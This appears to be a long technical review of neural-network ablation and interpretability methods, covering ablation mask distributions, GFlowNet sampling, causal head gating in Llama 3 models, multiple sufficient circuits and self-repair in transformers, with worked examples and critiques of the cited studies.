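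Wasserstein distance agrees better with a measure of activations than with another measure of the same mask distributions. When mask entries are independent, the Wasserstein distance is the sum, over units, of the differences between the two tasks' marginal probabilities. For example, A and C differ by 0.96 on each of two units, which adds up to 1.92. With few dependencies, the measure comes close to comparing two lists of 24 numbers, much as cosine similarity does, and marginal probabilities partly follow activations. The 0.89 is what one would expect if interactions contribute little to the distances, so it doesn't test how well the method handles interactions.

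The third measure, mask-performance correlation, correlates the two tasks' scores across every mask, without using a mask distribution. It is high when the same masks hurt both tasks. Its correlation with cosine similarity was only 0.50. Nam and colleagues take this to mean that weighting masks by their success is important for capturing the representation accurately.

That conclusion assumes that cosine similarity is the right standard. The mask-performance correlation comes directly from interventions, so its disagreement with the activations could also mean that tasks with similar activations often need different units. However, a good reason not to rely on this correlation is that it counts all masks equally. Fewer than 0.1% of the masks silence four units or fewer, so the correlation, unlike the mask distributions, mostly compares how two tasks fail in a badly damaged network.

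### One small network and one dataset

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results come from one architecture trained on one dataset. The findings held across the ten copies, so they don't depend on a single training run. But all ten learned the same 36 tasks from the same 350 items, so we can't tell from them whether the findings would hold in another kind of network.

Versions of the study appeared at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, and at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2026. They report the same work, so they count as one piece of evidence. No independent replication appears to exist so far. The 2026 language-model studies mentioned above use related ideas but do not compute a distribution over all masks.

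The published results also do not show how much the findings depend on replacing activations with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments on language models with mean ablation for this reason. In the ISC model, the correlation of 0.661 between activation and importance would be a good result to check first, using means over several tasks. Units with low activation would then no longer have near-zero importance by default.

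## Estimating the distribution without trying every mask

Computing the exact ablation mask distribution requires scoring every mask on every task. For the ISC model, that is 16,777,216 masks × 36 tasks, or about 604 million evaluations. Nam and colleagues put the time at nearly 100 hours on a GPU, the kind of processor used to train neural networks. Each additional unit doubles the time. The table assumes one GPU running at a constant speed.

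| Units | Masks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16.8 million | 100 hours |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 200 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 9 months |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 750 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 12.5 billion years |

The ISC model is small, but its context-dependent layer has 64 units and therefore 2^64 possible masks, too many for the exact method. Nam and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), to produce masks with roughly the right probabilities after scoring only a small share of them.

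### Building a mask one zero at a time

A GFlowNet builds an object in a series of random steps. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the probability of producing each object is proportional to its reward. Here the objects are masks and the reward is the odds of a mask's score. The GFlowNet starts with a mask of all ones. At each step it either silences one more unit or stops, and the final mask is the sample.

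*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a flowing liquid. A fixed amount enters at the starting point and divides at every junction according to the probabilities of the next steps. In a trained GFlowNet, the amount that drains out at each object equals that object's reward. For masks, the total amount is the sum of all the odds, and the fraction that drains out at a mask is its probability in the AMD.

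The forward policy P_F sets how the liquid divides at each mask. P_F(m′ | m) is the probability of going from mask m to mask m′, which has one more zero, and P_F(stop | m) is the probability of stopping at m.

The backward policy is needed because different routes lead to the same mask. A mask with 12 zeros can be reached in 12! (about 479 million) different orders. The backward policy P_B(m | m′) is the share of the flow into m′ that comes from m.

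Suppose a layer has two units, and the network scores 0.90 with unit 1 running and 0.50 without it, regardless of unit 2. The odds are 9 for (1, 1), 9 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 1 for (0, 0). They add up to 20, so the AMD gives these masks probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If half of the flow into (0, 0) comes from each of the two masks before it, the correct forward policy is:

| Current mask | Stop | Silence unit 1 | Silence unit 2 |
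|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| (1, 0) | 0.947 | 0.053 | – |
| (0, 1) | 0.667 | – | 0.333 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | – | – |

The GFlowNet reaches (0, 0) through (1, 0) with probability 0.475 × 0.053 and through (0, 1) with probability 0.075 × 0.333. Each product is 0.025, and they sum to the required 0.05.

### The detailed-balance loss

To learn such a policy, the GFlowNet needs an error that it can compute without knowing the final answer. Detailed balance supplies one by requiring the flow along each step to be the same whichever end one computes it from. If F(m) is the total flow through mask m, then

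F(m) P_F(m′ | m) = F(m′) P_B(m | m′).

The part of the flow that stops at m has to equal its odds, R(m), so F(m) P_F(stop | m) = R(m), and F(m) = R(m) / P_F(stop | m). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the theory, shows that this substitution removes the need to learn F separately, provided that every state is a possible stopping point. All masks are. Substituting for both flows gives

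R(m′) P_B(m | m′) P_F(stop | m) = R(m) P_F(m′ | m) P_F(stop | m′).

The loss for a step is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced this loss for building graphs one edge at a time. It uses the odds of only two masks, so it doesn't require the sum over all 16.8 million.

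For the trajectory that silences unit 2, then unit 1, and then stops, the table compares the correct policy with an untrained one that gives every available action the same probability. The factors in each product are in the same order as in the equation.

| Step | Policy | Left side | Right side | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | untrained | 9 × 1 × 0.333 = 3 | 9 × 0.333 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.48 |
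| (1, 0) to (0, 0) | untrained | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 9 × 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 8.35 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | correct | 9 × 1 × 0.45 = 4.05 | 9 × 0.475 × 0.947 = 4.05 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (0, 0) | correct | 1 × 0.5 × 0.947 = 0.47 | 9 × 0.053 × 1 = 0.47 | 0 |

Most of the untrained policy's loss comes from the second step, because at (1, 0) the policy silences the needed unit half the time. Gradient descent lowers the probability of silencing that unit and raises the probability of stopping at (1, 0).

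The even split in the backward policy was arbitrary. If 90% of the flow into (0, 0) came from (1, 0), the forward probabilities would change, but the GFlowNet would still stop at each mask as often as before. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) states that any backward policy with positive probabilities is compatible with the right distribution. Deleu and colleagues suggest fixing the backward policy in advance, for example as uniform. Nam and colleagues learn it along with the forward policy.

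The GFlowNet has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. It takes a mask as input and has 49 outputs: 24 for choosing the next unit to silence, 24 for the backward policy and one for stopping. It has about 2.2 million weights and biases, roughly five times as many as the ISC model.

### Training on one mask in a hundred

During training, the GFlowNet builds 250 new masks after every 100 updates. It usually follows its current policy, but each step has a 5% chance of being random. The updates use steps drawn from a store of the first 167,772 masks it explored, which is 1% of all possible masks.

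Starting from the intact network makes good use of this small budget. An untrained policy that chooses uniformly at random among its available actions is equally likely to stop after any number of removals from 0 to 24. A fifth of its masks therefore silence four units or fewer, compared with fewer than 0.1% of all masks. Masks this close to the intact network are the most likely to work.

But if the store does keep only the first masks that fill it, a better-trained GFlowNet can't add the masks it proposes later. Occasional random steps may not make up for this. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) warns that such exploration can keep returning to regions the GFlowNet has already learned well, while the GFlowNet still misrepresents other regions that are also likely.

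The GFlowNet has to generalise to the other 99% of masks. Bengio and colleagues concede that training would be as intractable as the older sampling methods if the good objects followed no pattern. The good masks in the ISC model probably follow a simple pattern. If most units act separately, a unit that can be silenced harmlessly in the stored masks can usually be silenced harmlessly in the rest.

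### How close the samples come

Nam and colleagues tested the GFlowNet where they already had the exact answer. They compared 100,000 masks sampled from it with samples from the true AMD and from a uniform distribution, using three measures and 200 bootstraps (random resamplings of the data that show how much a result varies by chance). The GFlowNet's samples closely matched the true distribution and took about 1% of the computation needed for the exact answer.

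The GFlowNet's mean fell within the true distribution's 95% interval for 10 of the 36 tasks (27.8%) on one measure, 6 (16.7%) on another and 3 (8.33%) on the third. The mean of a sampler with no systematic error should fall inside for about 30 or more tasks, even allowing for chance variation in its samples.

These failures may be small. With 100,000 samples, the 95% interval for a probability near one half extends only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so the test can detect errors that would hardly change a unit's importance. A more serious limitation is that the published comparison uses only one copy of the ISC model, while the other analyses use ten.

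### The case against Markov chain Monte Carlo

The standard alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes small random changes to one sample to get the next. An earlier version of the study called both MCMC and generative networks promising directions. In the later version, Nam and colleagues argue against MCMC because strong dependencies between units could make the chain slow to explore the masks.

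Gibbs sampling, a common form of MCMC, shows what the worry is. As De Sa, Olukotun and Ré (2016), in *Ensuring Rapid Mixing and Low Bias for Asynchronous Gibbs Sampling*, describe it, each step picks one variable at random and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. For a mask, the probability of keeping the chosen unit is

odds with the unit / (odds with the unit + odds without it).

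This also avoids summing over all masks, and each step requires at most one new evaluation. In the two-unit example, the chain keeps unit 1 with probability 9/10 and unit 2 with probability 1/2.

In the earlier case, the network scores 0.95 with both units or neither, and 0.05 with only one. To get from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the chain has to pass through a mask that fails, and it moves to one only about once in 362 steps. Half of the time it then goes straight back, so it stays near one good mask for hundreds of steps before it finds the other. A GFlowNet avoids this problem when generating samples because it builds each one from scratch.

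But the entropy drop of 4.62% that Nam and colleagues measured suggests that dependencies in the ISC model are weak. When dependencies are weak enough, Gibbs sampling is fast. De Sa and colleagues measure them by the total influence, α. For each variable, one adds up the largest change that each other variable can make to its probabilities, and α is the largest of these sums. If α is below 1, then n variables need at most about

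n / (1 − α) × log(1/ε)

steps before every single variable's probabilities are within ε of the truth. A layer of 24 units with one redundant pair and no other dependencies has an α of about 0.5. Getting within 0.01 then takes at most 222 steps. Even with no dependencies at all, a chain must redraw every unit at least once, as *Rapidly Mixing Gibbs Sampling for a Class of Factor Graphs* (2015) points out, and for 24 units this takes about 91 steps on average. With 167,772 evaluations, the chain could redraw each unit about 7,000 times.

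A small entropy drop doesn't guarantee a small α. The earlier example of a task that needs all of ten units has an entropy drop of only 5.5%, but its α is about 4.5. De Sa and colleagues' bound doesn't apply there, and a chain could spend a long time among failing masks before finding one that works. Gibbs sampling might therefore be slow on some tasks, but the study's measurements give no reason to expect this. Nam and colleagues had already scored every mask, so they could have checked with little computation by running a chain that used those scores.

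Evidence from other problems is also inconclusive. On graphs with five nodes, where Deleu and colleagues could compute all 29,281 possible graphs, their GFlowNet's estimates correlated strongly with the exact values. They also used it to infer signalling pathways between proteins from measurements that included experimental interventions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the GFlowNet scored 0.700, an MCMC method 0.665 and the exact distribution 0.816. With the observational data alone, the GFlowNet's distribution largely resembled those of two MCMC methods. Its best group of equivalent graphs scored higher than one method's and lower than the other's.

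### Treating the units as independent

Weak dependencies also suggest a much simpler approximation. It keeps each unit's marginal probability and draws the mask entries independently:

Q(m) = the product, over all units, of pᵢ if unit i is kept and 1 − pᵢ if it is silenced.

Q needs 24 numbers per task. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is exactly the sum of the units' entropies minus their joint entropy. In the ISC model, this divergence averages at most about 1.1 bits, so for masks drawn from the true distribution, Q's probability is typically within about a factor of two of the true probability.

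Q would be a natural baseline for the GFlowNet, but Nam and colleagues compare the GFlowNet only with uniform and true samples. Uniform samples are easy to beat. If a task strongly needs eight units and the rest are incidental, the uniform distribution is about 7.8 bits from the true one. A model can also match the true samples closely without learning any dependencies between units, so the comparison can't show whether the GFlowNet learned them. Unit importance, summed importance and the best correlation with learning order all use only the marginal probabilities, which Q reproduces exactly.

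An experimenter would still have to estimate those 24 numbers. They could score 167,772 random masks and weight each by its odds, which is about as simple as sampling orders for Shapley values. If a task needs six units, about 2,600 of the masks will keep all six, enough to estimate the marginal probabilities of the other units to within about two percentage points. If it needs fifteen, only about five masks will keep them all, too few for useful estimates. In that case, Gibbs sampling or a GFlowNet would be more worthwhile, and gates learned by gradient descent might be too.

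### Long trajectories

Nam and colleagues warn that the difficulty of training a GFlowNet "grows rapidly with the number of ablatable units". More units mean longer trajectories, which make it harder to work out which steps led to a good or bad result (the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning).

Detailed balance is checked one step at a time, so an error in one part of a trajectory affects the rest only after many updates. *Trajectory balance* (2022) proposes comparing the forward and backward probabilities of the whole trajectory to improve credit assignment. Credit assignment is easier with masks because every intermediate mask has its own odds, so the GFlowNet can receive a reward before the end of the trajectory.

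*GFlowOut* (2022) uses a GFlowNet to generate dropout masks. It keeps trajectories short by choosing the mask for an entire layer in one step. For masks on a single layer, this would mean treating the units as independent.

Removing one unit at a time takes many steps when a layer has many incidental units, because a good mask typically silences about half of them. In a layer of 4,000 units, nearly all incidental to the task, a typical trajectory would have about 2,000 steps, and almost all of them would remove units that don't matter.

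## Masks and gates in language models

A language model has far too many parts for anyone to score every mask. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads. Masking only whole heads still allows 2^1,024 masks, a number with 309 digits. A GFlowNet that removed one head at a time would need trajectories of several hundred steps. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) used less computation by replacing the zeros and ones with gates, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and finding good values by gradient descent.

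### One gate for each attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, while attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. For each position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the position's query with the keys of the positions up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

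output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, d is the length of a key, and the softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their outputs with another matrix, and adds the result to its input vectors.

The gate multiplies a head's output just before that last matrix, so a gate of 0.5 halves the output. Nam and colleagues freeze the model's weights and adjust only the gates to make the model predict a task's target text as well as possible. The method learns one number per head and takes a few minutes of computation, even for models with billions of weights. It works on any collection of prompts and answers and doesn't require a prior hypothesis about what the heads do.

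### Why one fit is not enough

A single fit can't show why a gate ended up near 1. The model may need that head, or the head may make no difference to the task, in which case the gate gets no gradient and stays at its starting value, which could also be near 1.

Nam and colleagues therefore add a small push to the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(target | prompt, gates) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(gate).

The first sum runs over the examples and the second over the heads. The function σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that the second sum can't outweigh the first. A positive λ pushes every gate towards 1, which keeps the head, and a negative λ pushes every gate towards 0, which removes it. The first fit uses λ = 0. Two more fits start from its result, one with a positive λ, which gives the gates G⁺, and one with a negative λ, which gives G⁻. Because both fits start from the same point, differences between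 G⁺ and G⁻ should come from λ rather than from unrelated paths through the optimisation.

A toy calculation shows how large an effect a head needs to resist removal. Suppose that opening a gate g from 0 to 1 raises the total log-probability of the targets by s, in proportion to g. With g = σ(z), a change in z changes g at the rate g(1 − g), so the task and the push balance when

s × g(1 − g) = |λ|.

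Since g(1 − g) is at most 1/4, the gate can stay open only if s is at least 4|λ|. It settles at 0.89 when s = 10|λ| and falls toward 0 when s = 3|λ|. A gate that stays open settles at 0.5 or above, so 0.5 is a sensible cut-off. λ therefore sets how small an effect must be to count as no effect.

The next table applies this to three heads, with s equal to 10|λ|, 0 and −10|λ|. It treats the ends of the clipped range as 0 and 1.

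| Head | Fit with λ = 0 | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation: G⁻ | Interference: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needed | near 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| incidental | wherever it started | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| interfering | near 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Nam and colleagues call the needed heads "facilitating" and the incidental ones "irrelevant". The irrelevance formula here comes from their summary of the three roles. Their running text has G⁻ × (1 − G⁺) instead, which must be a mistake, because it equals 0 for the incidental head in the table.

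The two fits still have trouble with backups. If either of two heads is enough, the push towards removal closes one gate, and the other stays open because its head is now needed. The method labels one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, although they are interchangeable, and small differences in the starting values determine which head gets which label. Under the mask distribution, by contrast, two such units get the same low importance.

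### Results in Llama 3

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used syntax problems, commonsense questions and worked solutions to mathematics problems, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. The table shows the share of heads that scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
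| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics uses more heads because it is more complex and takes several steps. Target length may also contribute. As printed, the loss sums the log-probability over the whole target text, and a worked solution is much longer than the answer to a multiple-choice question. A head that helps a little with each token would then have a larger total effect in mathematics, and could be kept there despite a push that removes it in the other tasks. This wouldn't happen if the code averages over tokens, or if Nam and colleagues scaled λ to target length.

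They also report that the four models' scores agree closely, with an average correlation of 99.2%. The models have different numbers of heads, so this presumably compares the distributions of scores rather than individual heads. Two models can have matching distributions even if quite different heads matter in each. Any two steadily rising curves also tend to correlate strongly, so 99.2% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

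To check the labels, Nam and colleagues started from the G⁺ gates, sorted the heads by each score, and switched them on and off cumulatively from the top of the list. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the targets, and removing irrelevant heads barely changed it. Removing interfering heads raised it until none were left. So the gates predict the effects of real ablations. But the researchers kept the other heads at the values from the same fit, so the check doesn't show that a head would have the same effect in the intact model or alongside a different set of heads.

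### The same head in ten fits

The results vary a lot with the seed. The table gives the percentage of heads that were facilitating in all ten fits and, after the slash, in at least one.

| Task | 1B | 3B | 3B, instruction-tuned | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Commonsense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

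The 1B model has 512 heads. For syntax, 6 of them (1.2%) were facilitating in all ten fits and 369 (72%) in at least one. If every fit found the same heads, both percentages would be about 26%. If each fit independently picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would be facilitating at least once and practically none all ten times. Syntax is closer to the random case, while mathematics has a sizeable group of heads that are consistently facilitating.

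In the 1B model, 72.1% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one of the ten fits and 57.2% interfered with it in at least one, so at least 29% must have done both. Only 0.2% interfered in all ten.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task, and that a head's role, and therefore its label, depends on which other heads are active. This is plausible, since backup heads and heads that cancel each other would produce that pattern. But unstable gates could also come from an optimiser that stops at mediocre solutions. The conclusion requires each fit's surviving heads to do the task about equally well by themselves, and the seed percentages don't establish that. A label from one fit means very little for syntax, and Nam and colleagues advise that several fits may be needed.

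### Checks against a more targeted method

Causal mediation analysis starts from a hypothesis about what a head does. For example, a prompt may list ten words with their opposites, then an eleventh word whose opposite the model must give. The experimenter shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer show what the task is, then copies in one head's output from the unshuffled prompt. If this restores the right answer, that head carries information about the task.

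Nam and colleagues repeated two earlier mediation analyses on the instruction-tuned 3B model, one with six word tasks and one with abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. The heads that mediation picked out had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, reasoning that a head may belong to one sufficient set and not another. This standard is generous, since about 70% of heads reach 0.5 at least once in the broader tasks. The result suggests that gating seldom misses an important head, but a high score in at least one fit is poor evidence that a head is important. Nam and colleagues likewise describe their method as favouring sensitivity over precision.

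A contrastive version fits one set of gates to keep one skill and destroy another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate learning a task from examples from following a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five of the word tasks and tested them on the sixth. With gates meant to keep learning from examples, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, and from 98% to 0% when it gave an instruction. Gates meant to keep instruction following separated the skills much less well. Accuracy fell to 0% with examples, but it also fell from 98% to 21% with an instruction. Across the six held-out tasks, learning from examples stayed robust in four when the gates were meant to keep it, and instruction following did so in three.

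Researchers have begun to use gates to change models as well as to study them. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) silence about six to eight heads to reduce overconfident errors on multiple-choice questions (*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*).

### What "needed" means when several sets suffice

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different solutions to the same task. They masked connections between components of GPT-2 instead of whole heads, and trained the mask on completing sentences about John and Mary with the right name. After finding one set of connections that did the task with everything else set to zero, they searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections.

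| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 (3.56%) | 1,289 (3.97%) |
| Accuracy with only these | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with all the others | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The sets share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either set. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

In the bottom row, removing set A leaves 1,193 of set B's 1,289 connections in place, along with about 30,000 others, yet the model can only guess between the two names. This is strange because set B works by itself. Either set B needs the 96 connections it shares with set A, or some of the 30,000 others interfere when set A is missing. In the second case, set B is sufficient alone but not when those other connections are present, and it would be misleading to picture A and B as two independent copies of the mechanism.

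Chen and colleagues then found 20 good sets, and the more sets they found, the fewer connections all the sets shared. One set had only three connections, and the search found other good sets after any one of those three was removed. Chen and colleagues argue that the intact model contains many mechanisms for the task. I think this goes further than the evidence. A search over more than 30,000 connections covers an enormous number of possible masks, and some may make the model do the task by a route it doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues' worry about hidden pathways applies fully to a set of three connections that works when everything else is zero.

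*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes circuits that have different parts but are functionally interchangeable. It cites work by Méloux and colleagues on simpler networks, where the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with network size.

A head can therefore be "needed" in at least three senses. It may belong to every sufficient set, to one particular set that stops working without it, or to at least one sufficient set. The heads that are facilitating in all ten fits approximate the first sense, and those that are facilitating in at least one fit approximate the third. For syntax in the 1B model, the first group has 6 heads and the second has 369.

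The middle meaning is easy to satisfy by construction. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a search to find groups of heads whose joint removal gives a chosen target response a probability above 0.5. Leaving a single head out of its group undid the effect for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in these groups. Nearly all of them look essential because the search had already discarded every head it could without losing the effect. In the 50 groups with two or more heads, no head produced the effect when removed alone.

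### Removing any combination of unimportant parts

Causal head gating tests one final set of gates per fit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. It requires that, for each input separately, any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts can be removed, fully or partially.

Two parts that cancel illustrate the reason for the stricter demand. Suppose one adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the unimportant parts together would let both count as unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so both are important under the stricter demand.

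The requirement also rules out fake explanations. One could invent a separate part for each text in the dataset, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare all the other parts unimportant there. This would reproduce every output but amount to a lookup table. It fails when a few of the "unimportant" parts are left on, because they change the output.

The parts in question are pieces of the weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. Such a piece detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A leftover term makes the sum exact, and always counts as unimportant. A second neural network reads the model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The mask for a piece is then

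m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. A piece with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1.

Training draws r at random for some masks. For the others, the adversarial masks, it uses gradient ascent to find the r that changes the output most. Gradient descent then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce the change in output under both kinds of mask, while further penalties keep the number of important pieces low. Random masks alone aren't enough, because a few destructive combinations hardly affect an average over random draws. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with only random masks, an adversarial search could find masks that damaged the output more than random ones did.

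They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It has 24 matrices, which they split into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average only 205 had any importance at a given position. The next table gives the model's loss on new text, in nats. (A rise of 1 nat means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7, on a geometric average.)

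| Mask, without the leftover term | Loss |
|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 |
| all pieces kept | 2.72 |
| random masks | 2.84 |
| only pieces with some importance | 2.94 |
| only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Keeping only the important pieces raises the loss by 0.23 nats to 2.94, which lowers the probability of the right token by about a fifth. The original model reached the same loss after about 12% of its training.

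The adversary does far more damage. The next table shows the divergence between the masked and original outputs, where 0 means they are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So the decomposition doesn't meet its own requirement, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would like the decomposition to be more robust.

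They also argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. For example, 10,000 unused pieces might each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 1 or −1, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones leaves about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, even though the model wasn't using any of the pieces. To make this harder, the test has to use the same r for every text in a batch of 128, which favours faults that recur across texts over noise that happens to line up in one. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, and they suggest judging it by the ablations one plans to carry out.

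The stricter requirement handles backups better than removing parts one at a time. If either of two parts is enough, at least one must count as important, because some combination removes both. The penalty on the number of important parts then favours marking exactly one as important, but the requirement doesn't determine which. Like gating, it therefore doesn't produce a unique answer.

### A feature with many carriers

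*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a null result that would mislead. Oskin trained a 12-layer language model in which part of each feed-forward block consists of products of sigmoid activations. For two such activations A and B, the unit A × B is high when both are high ("A and B"), and A × (1 − B) is high when A is high and B is low ("A and not B"). Each layer has 768 of these product units and 2,304 ordinary ones.

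One pair of units in the first layer separates function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Silencing the pair's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, so the pair is incidental by the usual test.

Oskin then removed features instead of individual units. He started with the direction in the layer's output that distinguishes function words from content words, and subtracted the output's component along it, regardless of which units contributed. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a feature that marks sentence boundaries, the figure was 228. He concludes that many units carry each feature, so silencing any one of them has no effect, and that researchers should ablate directions rather than units in such networks.

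The comparison with a random direction makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. A layer's output usually varies much more along some directions than others, and a random direction usually captures little of that variation. Removing any strongly varying direction might therefore do far more damage, whatever it represents. A fairer control would be another direction with the same variance. The damage at function words was also only 1.6 times as concentrated as for the random direction, compared with 4.2 times for the sentence-boundary feature at its own positions. Still, the feature clearly matters more than the result for the single unit indicated.

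Whole blocks show a similar pattern. Silencing the product units in the first layer alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats. Doing the same in any one of the other eleven layers raised it only a little, and the twelve single-layer increases add up to about 3.5 nats. Silencing the product units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats. With the first layer's units already silenced, silencing those in the other eleven layers therefore added 2.93 nats, more than twice the 1.27 nats that their separate increases add up to.

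That excess suggests backups, but a badly damaged network can also fail for other reasons. As a control, Oskin silenced an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units in every layer, which raised the loss by 4.63 nats, nearly as much. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing so many units at once rather than from any special role of the product units.

### Self-repair

Backups can be passive, with each carrier doing the same thing whether or not the others are present. In self-repair, other components change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. This couldn't happen between the task units of the ISC model because they receive no input from one another. In a transformer, every later layer receives the output of the earlier ones, so it can respond when a part is missing. Chen and colleagues describe two well-known cases. In GPT-2, certain heads that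 are normally almost inactive take over supplying a name when the usual heads are ablated. The "hydra effect" is a similar takeover after an important head or layer is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components don't really switch on. In their account, the component was already opposing the ablated part in the intact model, and the ablation only releases that opposition. They call it a counterweight. To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the information that distinguishes a true statement from a false one, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. They predict a straight line:

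contribution of the other component = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is its contribution at dose 0 and γ is a fixed slope, negative for a counterweight. A backup that waits for a failure would instead stay flat until the signal had weakened enough, and then rise.

Suppose a neuron contributes 5 to the correct answer, and a counterweight has an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −2.

| Dose | Neuron | Counterweight | Total |
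|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0 (information removed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the neuron's information lowers the total by 3, although its direct contribution was 5. The counterweight offsets the other 2 while following the same rule as before the removal. The drop of 3 correctly measures what the network loses, but it understates the neuron's direct contribution.

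Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2, on the John and Mary task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

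This is good evidence against a sudden switch for most of these components. The evidence for an exact straight line is weaker because, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, any smooth curve would pass a test at two intermediate points fairly well. They chose the 81 components for their weights, which connect them to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different. The line holds only within the normal range of the signal, and zeroing a component can push the signal outside that range.

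*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, another small language model. As the ten were removed one by one, the heads that suppress copying grew steadily less active until they had almost stopped, apparently because they had less to counteract. Other heads acted as backups and increased their contribution. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to these backups didn't trigger this response. The signal that makes the backups compensate must therefore reach them indirectly, so knowing which components read the ablated part directly isn't enough to predict the compensation.

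A null result from a single ablation can therefore reflect self-repair, as well as inactivity or passive backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tests for repair by comparing the measured output with a baseline in which the other components can't respond to the ablation. If performance holds up under ordinary ablation but falls when later components are fixed at their intact outputs, the ablated part was contributing and the rest of the network compensated for its removal.

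## Active units that a network does not need

In the ISC model, a unit's importance generally rose with its activation (correlation 0.661), but many highly active units had low importance. The mismatch is larger in some other networks. It also occurs with more refined measures, such as how selectively a unit responds to one kind of input or how well one can read the right answer from it.

### What drives a unit and what its output drives

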